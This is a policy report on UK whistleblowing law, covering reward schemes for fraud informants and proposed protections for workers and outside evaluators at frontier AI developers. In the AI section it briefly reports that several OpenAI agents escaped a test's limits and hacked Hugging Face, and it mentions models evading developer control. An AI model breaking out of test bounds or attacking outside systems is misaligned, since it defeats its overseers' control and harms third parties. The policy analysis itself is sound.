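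British informants already use the American schemes. The SEC consistently receives more tips from Canada and the United Kingdom than from any other foreign countries. In 2021 people outside the United States sent 11% of the SEC's tips but were about 20% of the informants it rewarded. Ephgrave called this a "brain drain" of intelligence, because American authorities collect the resulting fines. A British reward might bring some of these cases to British authorities, though informants who could choose would still have reason to prefer a country with larger penalties and no cap on rewards.

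The SFO receives few reports from whistleblowers at present. Westminster Brief's *Serious Fraud Office* records an MP telling the Commons in March 2026 that only 10% of the SFO's fraud referrals came from whistleblowers. The number of whistleblowing reports fell by about 10% in 2024–25, according to Hogan Lovells' *SFO publishes updated annual report on whistleblowing disclosures for 2024–25*, and the SFO opened eight new investigations that year. Unless it gets more staff, extra tips may only add to its backlog, and it might pay no more than a few people a year.

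### Juries and paid witnesses

Jo Mackie, a partner at the law firm Michelmores, told Ward-Brennan that the scheme was "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question a whistleblower's financial motives. In a criminal trial, the company's barrister could tell the jury that the main witness stood to make millions from a conviction. The prosecution would have to disclose the reward, since it must hand over material that might help the defence.

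The SEC's record does not resolve this objection. The SEC brings civil cases, which companies often settle, so its informants seldom face a jury, whereas the SFO has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

The risk depends on how the SFO uses the informant. If the engineering company's own emails prove the bribes, the jury need not trust the consultant, and she may not have to give evidence. RUSI's *UK should pay whistleblowers to cut financial crime, says think-tank* (2024) quotes a *Financial Times* article in which Lockhart makes a similar point, that an insider who can supply the emails "just changes the game". The objection is much stronger in a case about what two directors said to each other in private.

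Ministers could also reduce the problem by paying for useful information whatever the verdict. South Korea's anti-corruption commission can pay up to about $391,000 for information that saved or earned the government money, even without a successful prosecution. Senior officials in American and Canadian schemes told Lockhart they would like a similar power. A witness paid this way would have less reason to exaggerate, but the government could no longer promise that every reward came from money it had recovered.

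### Moral hazard and false reports

Rewards could tempt someone who discovers a fraud to let it grow. A consultant who expects 10% of the penalty, for example, gains by waiting until the company has paid more bribes and faces a larger penalty. In 2014, British regulators also feared that people in financial markets would entrap one another to collect rewards.

The American and Canadian schemes cut the reward for anyone who delays unreasonably. The rule on original information also discourages waiting, because someone else may report first. People who took part in the wrongdoing can still receive money, although the SEC pays nothing to those convicted of a related crime. The US tax authority, by contrast, paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a private banker who helped it expose tax evasion through the Swiss bank UBS, after he had served two and a half years in prison for his own part.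 American taxpayers benefited overall, but a British minister might struggle to defend such a payment.

Ian Hargreaves, a partner at Quillon Law, sees a more basic difficulty. He told Ward-Brennan that many people see whistleblowing as a "public and social duty" and not a way to make a profit. Evidence about how well rewards work cannot settle that disagreement. But Britain already pays people who report tax evasion and cartels, so those who object to paying people who report bribery need to explain the difference.

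Money may also attract malicious or hopeless reports, a concern that Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* raises about HMRC's scheme. The SEC makes informants submit their information under penalty of perjury. In *Review urges UK government to reform disclosure and fraud offences*, Melanie Ryan of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the offence Fisher proposed would partly address the concern. It would deter liars, but most weak tips probably come from people who sincerely believe them. American lawyers filter out some of these because they usually get paid only if their client does, so they have little reason to take a bad case.

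### Reporting to the employer first

Companies worry that staff hoping for a reward will go straight to the authorities with problems a manager could have fixed quickly. When the American and Canadian schemes were being designed, financial firms lobbied for a rule that whistleblowers must report internally before they could qualify. Policymakers refused, because the person who receives internal reports may be involved in the crime. Instead, they offered a larger reward to those who report internally first. They also restricted payments to directors, auditors and compliance officers who learn of wrongdoing through the company's own reporting system, so that the people who run the system do not profit from bypassing it.

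Lockhart concludes that rewards have strengthened companies' compliance, and Freshfields gives increased internal reporting as an example. A company that knows its staff could be paid for reporting outside the company has a reason to take their concerns seriously. This argument is plausible and suggests that companies' fears were exaggerated, but American firms have also improved their procedures for other reasons, including the size of the fines they face.

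HMRC's rules do less to encourage internal reporting. Informants must not let anyone know that they are making a report to HMRC. An employee who has already raised her concerns with her manager may still qualify for a reward, but HMRC does not offer her more for doing so. The SFO could copy the American bonus for people who report internally. The bonus would work better alongside the proposed duty on employers to follow up reports. Without that duty, it would encourage people to warn companies that are free to ignore them.

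### Why the Office bills leave rewards out

The American agencies that pay informants each have an "office of the whistleblower", but it does a different job from the body that British campaigners want. The SEC's is a team inside the regulator that sifts tips, passes the useful ones to investigators, keeps in touch with informants during cases, assesses their claims for rewards and publicises the scheme. Unlike the proposed British Office, it does not set standards for employers or order redress.

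None of the bills to create an Office of the Whistleblower sets a payment for information, though WhistleblowersUK's draft leaves room for rewards later. The bills' wide scope makes it hard to include a reward set as a percentage of a fine or of recovered money, because some reports, such as a nurse's report of an unsafe ward, may lead to neither. Paying an employer's accusers out of the employer's fine would also make it harder for the Office to convince the employer that it was impartial.

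The omission is a weakness if the aim is to catch more economic crime. A banker who expects to lose her career may want more than a promise of redress, and the American schemes would still pay her. Rewards also help whistleblowers pay for specialist lawyers, whom many in Britain cannot afford. White-collar crime lawyers described payment as an "inevitable" step in Hodge (2026), *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*.

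But rewards would not make up for poor protection. WilmerHale's *Rewarding Whistleblowers Will Only be Effective as Part of a Wider Package* (2024) argues that rewards will have little effect unless Parliament also protects whistleblowers better and penalises retaliation, and Lockhart reaches a similar conclusion. The consultant in Dubai could wait years for a reward that never came. If the engineering company meanwhile found out about her report and ended her contract, she would probably have no whistleblowing claim, because she is self-employed.

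## Adding AI-specific protections to a UK frontier AI bill

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often pay outside specialists to test whether a new model is dangerous. Like the consultant in Dubai, a self-employed tester who reports a danger and then loses the contract may have no whistleblowing claim. Some MPs and campaigners want better protection for people who work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Parliament could include that protection in a frontier AI bill, which would place binding duties on the companies that develop those models. But the government has never published such a bill, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea on 6 December 2026.

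### A bill promised in 2024 and rejected in 2026

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the commitment in weaker terms. No bill followed. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

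In July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what companies were required to report about such incidents. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator, mainly to deal with discrimination, invasions of privacy and the lack of redress for people whom AI harms.

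The call for whistleblower protection came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 13 October, the day after the whistleblowing consultation opened, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later, the committee published the first report from its AI inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The last is "Insufficient protection for whistleblowers". The committee wants the government to close all ten, and suggests measures including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This is the most prominent proposal so far for whistleblower protection in British AI law, but ministers do not have to accept it, and nobody appears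 to have drafted a clause for them to adopt.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier had used AI tools (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He also read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models". Much of that work happens before a model is released, when few people outside the company can see it. Burnham responded with a set of principles for AI safety.

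Reynolds ruled out going further the following Sunday. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a national law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

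The argument about access is much weaker when applied to whistleblower protection. A rule against punishing a London researcher for reporting a danger would not require her company to hand over a model or delay a release, and companies with staff in Britain already have to obey PIDA. Parliament could therefore protect AI workers without passing a frontier AI bill.

Reynolds is also one of the two ministers the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade names on the October whistleblowing consultation. According to Osborne Clarke, the consultation considers whether the present categories of wrongdoing "adequately cover AI risks and corruption". Ministers have not proposed a new category.

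The government is seeking some powers over AI companies through another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 19 October it tabled an amendment that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause, apparently this amendment, that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. With these powers, an authority could eventually act on some whistleblowers' reports, but probably only those about cyber security.

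### How much of the problem British law already covers

Much of the case for AI-specific protection comes from the United States. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

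British law depends less on illegality, because PIDA's health and safety category covers lawful dangers too. The difficulty is the word "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal read as more probable than not in a 2003 case about a possible breach of a legal obligation. On that reading, a researcher who sees a 5% chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic cannot call the epidemic likely. She could argue that a 5% chance of mass death endangers people now, which is all the category requires, but a tribunal might disagree. A warning that thieves could steal a model is even harder to fit under health and safety.

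A UK employee may also be able to rely on foreign law, because section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* applies wherever the wrongdoing takes place and whichever country's law it breaks. California now bans developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and the EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. A London employee whose company is subject to either law could therefore report a breach of it as a "breach of a legal obligation", even though Britain has no such rule. The gap in the categories of wrongdoing the Act covers is therefore smaller than the American debate suggests, and it is shrinking as more countries regulate frontier AI.

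Finding somewhere to send a report is harder. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to understand one, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary co-operation. Ministers have not named it as a prescribed person. On the current list of prescribed persons, the body for dangers arising from office work is usually the local council, which can hardly judge whether an AI model would help someone design a virus.

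The definition of "worker" causes the other serious problem. Developers use contractors and outside testing firms to look for dangers that their own staff may have missed or have an interest in playing down. A self-employed tester with several clients will probably not count as a worker. An employee of a testing firm does count, but can normally bring a claim only against the firm, not the developer that pays it.

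### Six choices for anyone drafting a clause

Four foreign models show how a British clause might deal with these problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates frontier developers and protects some of their employees. The EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create federal protection, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the fourth model, is a guide for American legislators from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies.

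| Choice | SB 53 | EU AI Act | US bill | AIWI guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Catastrophic risks of listed kinds, and breaches of the Act | Breaches of the Act | Substantial and specific dangers, security flaws and breaches of federal law | Any danger to public health, public safety or national security, and breaches of the law |
| People covered | Employees responsible for dealing with safety risks | People with a work-related connection, including contractors and their staff | Employees and independent contractors, including former ones | The same, plus outside evaluators, directors, applicants and people who help |
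| Recipient | Managers, the state's Attorney General, federal authorities | Employers, national authorities, the EU AI Office and, in limited cases, the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The same, with confidential and anonymous channels |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief | What someone with similar expertise could reasonably believe |
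| Contract terms | Developers may not use them to prevent reports | Nobody can sign the rights away | Nobody can sign the rights away | Void, along with compulsory arbitration |
| Acting on reports | Large developers must run an anonymous channel and give monthly updates | Acknowledge within seven days and give feedback within three months | No duty | Monthly updates from companies, and deadlines for authorities |

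Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. These thresholds give companies some certainty, but a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may not know how many people it could hurt. PIDA already covers a danger to one person, so AI workers would lose protection if Parliament replaced its test with California's.

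The US bill uses no numbers. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, considers the bill's most important feature to be its protection for reports of danger even when the employer has broken no law. The bill also covers security weaknesses that could let foreign governments or criminals steal a model. However, it refers to a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, and a comparison by AIWI treats this wording as a limitation. An employee who reports a danger before the company has had time to respond might not be covered.

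A Colorado bill quoted by LawAI had simpler wording. It covered reports of "a substantial risk to public safety or security", whether or not the developer was complying with the law. That wording would suit Britain better, because a researcher could report a small chance of a very large disaster without having to show that it was probable.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves dealing with safety risks. An engineer who noticed a danger while fixing the billing system would have to rely on California's general whistleblowing law. The EU directive is much broader, covering self-employed people and contractors' staff. Ganz and Koch specifically include firms that assess AI risks and the people who work for them. They recommend protecting "persons", a legal term that includes companies, so that a testing firm could bring a claim if a developer dropped it for reporting bad results.

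They also want the law to protect reports made as part of normal work, since employers might argue that a safety tester who reports a danger is only doing her job. Britain has less need of this rule, because Ms Kong, the bank auditor, made her disclosures in the course of her ordinary work and lost her case for other reasons.

The EU has the clearest answer to who should receive reports. Its AI Office, which supervises developers of the most capable models, runs its own whistleblowing channel, so reports go to a body that can act on them. Ganz and Koch say that the recipient must have technical expertise and that an agency with the power to act matters as much as protecting the whistleblower. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but the country has no frontier AI regulator with the power to act.

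Ministers could name the Institute as a prescribed person by order, without a new Act. Workers would then have an obvious and well-informed place to report, though the Institute could only ask the company for an explanation. Developers might also become warier of giving the Institute early access if it collected complaints from their staff. A separate regulator could reduce this conflict by taking the reports and asking the Institute for technical advice. However, this would need an Act, and ministers fear that a new regulator would also put access at risk.

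Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting disclosures to the public, because they know of no American precedent. PIDA already protects such disclosures in narrow circumstances, so a British clause based on their guide should add to PIDA rather than replace it.

All four models protect people who had good reasons for a mistaken belief. The standard of similar expertise is useful for AI because specialists disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, as the Commons Library's *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes. A researcher's fear can be reasonable even if most of her colleagues do not share it. British tribunals already take a worker's expertise into account. Reports to prescribed persons also require a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, which is harder to meet for a tester who has seen only her own results. Ministers are considering whether to remove this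 requirement.

PIDA voids any agreement between a worker and an employer that prevents a protected disclosure. But someone who works for a developer's London subsidiary may hold shares in its American parent under a separate agreement. If the parent threatened to take back the shares, she might have to argue that PIDA covered that agreement. A clause in the UK bill could avoid this dispute by covering agreements with any company in the employer's group.

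Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with roughly half of it in shares or similar rewards. A British tribunal can compensate a whistleblower for lost shares because there is no upper limit on awards, but shares that can't be freely traded may be hard to value.

They also recommend temporary permission to stay for foreign whistleblowers who would otherwise lose their visas. Britain has the same problem, since a dismissed worker on a sponsored visa usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, far less than the wait for a tribunal hearing.

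**Acting on reports.** The 50-employee threshold for the duty to follow up reports would exclude some testing start-ups, and perhaps the London office of a foreign developer if the law counted only staff in Britain. A frontier AI bill could instead apply the duty to every company that develops or tests models above a certain capability. Monthly updates to the whistleblower, as in California, would make it harder for a company to ignore a report unnoticed. Somebody outside the company would still need to be able to check its response, because updates would not stop managers who were determined to release the model anyway.

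### One evaluator under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer hires a self-employed biologist in London, who works for several AI companies, to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her contract is for three months at £10,000 a month. In nine of her 40 tests, the model gives help that the developer's own policy classes as too dangerous to release. The developer releases the model with a safety report that describes her testing but leaves out those nine results. She emails the head of safety about the omission. Ten days later the developer ends her contract two months early, citing costs, and reminds her that she signed a confidentiality agreement.

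Under the present law, the content of her email would probably qualify, because the missing results suggest a danger to health and the safety report may also break Californian or EU law. She sent the email to the company responsible. But that company is one of several clients of her business, so a tribunal would probably find that she was not a worker. She could not claim the £20,000 she lost, and PIDA would not cancel the confidentiality agreement. A judge might refuse to enforce the agreement if disclosure served the public interest, but she would find that out only after the company had sued her.

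She would be only a little better off as an employee of a testing firm. If the developer complained and the firm sacked her to keep the contract, she could sue the firm. If the developer instead retaliated by giving the contract to another firm, nobody would have a whistleblowing claim against the developer unless a tribunal found that she had been working for it too.

Ministers might respond to the consultation by adding serious AI risks to the categories of wrongdoing, much as Parliament added sexual harassment. The UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers* says the sexual harassment change would bring "welcome clarity" and may encourage more workers to speak up. An AI category could do the same for employees of AI companies. It would not help the biologist, because her report already fits the list. She would be able to sue only if ministers also extended protection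 to self-employed contractors. Even then, her legal costs could be twice the £20,000 she lost in fees, so she might be wiser not to sue.

Whether an AI clause would help her would depend on which foreign model Parliament followed. California's definition would not protect her, because she is not an employee. The US bill would cover her as an independent contractor, and the misleading report would be strong evidence that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger. The EU's approach would protect her as a self-employed person reporting a breach and give her a supervisory body to send the results to.

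The rest of the frontier AI bill would matter more than the clause. If the bill required developers to publish accurate safety reports and a regulator enforced that duty, the regulator could demand the records of all 40 tests, compare them with the published report and order the company to correct it. If the regulator could also restrict releases, as the business committee wants, it could stop the company offering the model until the problem was fixed. PIDA would automatically protect an employee who reported that the company had left out results, because the omission would break a British legal obligation. Only contractors like the biologist would need an extra clause.

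An Office of the Whistleblower with the powers in the 2022 bill would protect the biologist whatever her employment status. The company would have to prove that it had not ended the contract because of her email, and the Office could order it to pay her the £20,000 without her hiring a lawyer. The Office could also demand the test records, within 24 hours if it declared the matter urgent. It would normally refer the danger to a regulator, but no regulator is responsible for frontier AI. The Office could investigate the missing results itself if it hired or borrowed experts. It could then order the company to deal with her report properly, but the bill gives it no clear power to take a dangerous model off the market.

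### An AI law or reform for everyone

Sayidali and colleagues argue that whistleblower law works best when legislators tailor it to the industry. A law specific to AI may also attract wider political support, since people who disagree about how to regulate AI can apparently agree that a company should not punish a researcher for reporting a danger. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, an earlier and broader Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed, approved of SB 53. In Britain, where the broader bill has stalled, campaigners might get further by asking for whistleblower protection by itself.

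Developers may object that these protections would put their trade secrets at risk. The test results in the biologist's case could interest competitors or help someone make a weapon. These risks are a good reason to restrict publication, but a weak reason to prevent confidential reports to a regulator. Bank employees already give the Financial Conduct Authority commercially sensitive information. The EU directive protects people from liability for breaching confidentiality only if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal wrongdoing. Under a similar rule, the biologist could send the regulator her nine results and the safety report, but not a copy of the model.

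The disagreement that Rough describes also supports an objection that nobody can define AI risks clearly enough for a statute. This would be a serious problem in a law banning dangerous models, since a company might not know whether it could sell its product. A whistleblowing law requires less of the company, which can comply by not punishing the person who made the report. Vague wording would still burden employers, because an employee facing dismissal for poor work could present a general worry about AI as a disclosure. Tribunals would have to reject such claims under the tests of information and reasonable belief, as they now do with doubtful health and safety claims.

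The objection about unequal treatment is harder to answer. Ganz and Koch would require a whistleblower to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The employer would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. The law would also presume retaliation if the employer acted within 90 days. These rules would help in disputes like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

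But a British nurse sacked after reporting an unsafe ward must also show that her report was the main reason for her dismissal. If Parliament required AI workers to show only that a report was part of the reason, an AI researcher would win a case that the nurse would lose on similar facts. A biologist who reported a dangerous virus in a university laboratory would have weaker protection than one who reported that a chatbot could describe the virus. Bank staff who noticed a frontier model misbehaving might also lack special protection, since they do not work for its developer.

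Finance and the NHS already have special whistleblowing arrangements, but these mostly put duties on organisations rather than strengthen workers' tribunal claims. AI law could follow the same pattern. Parliament would change the rules on proof, contractors and confidentiality agreements for every industry, while a frontier AI bill would set developers' safety duties and name the regulator that receives reports. A self-employed biologist who tests AI models would then have the same rights as a self-employed engineer who tests bridges, and each could report to a regulator that understood their field.

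Ministers could do some of this without a frontier AI bill. They could name the AI Security Institute as a prescribed person, and could probably use their existing power over the definition of "worker" to protect outside evaluators, along with contractors in other industries. The biologist could then report her nine results safely to people who understood them. But the Institute could not make the company correct its safety report, and Reynolds has rejected the kind of law that could give it that power.
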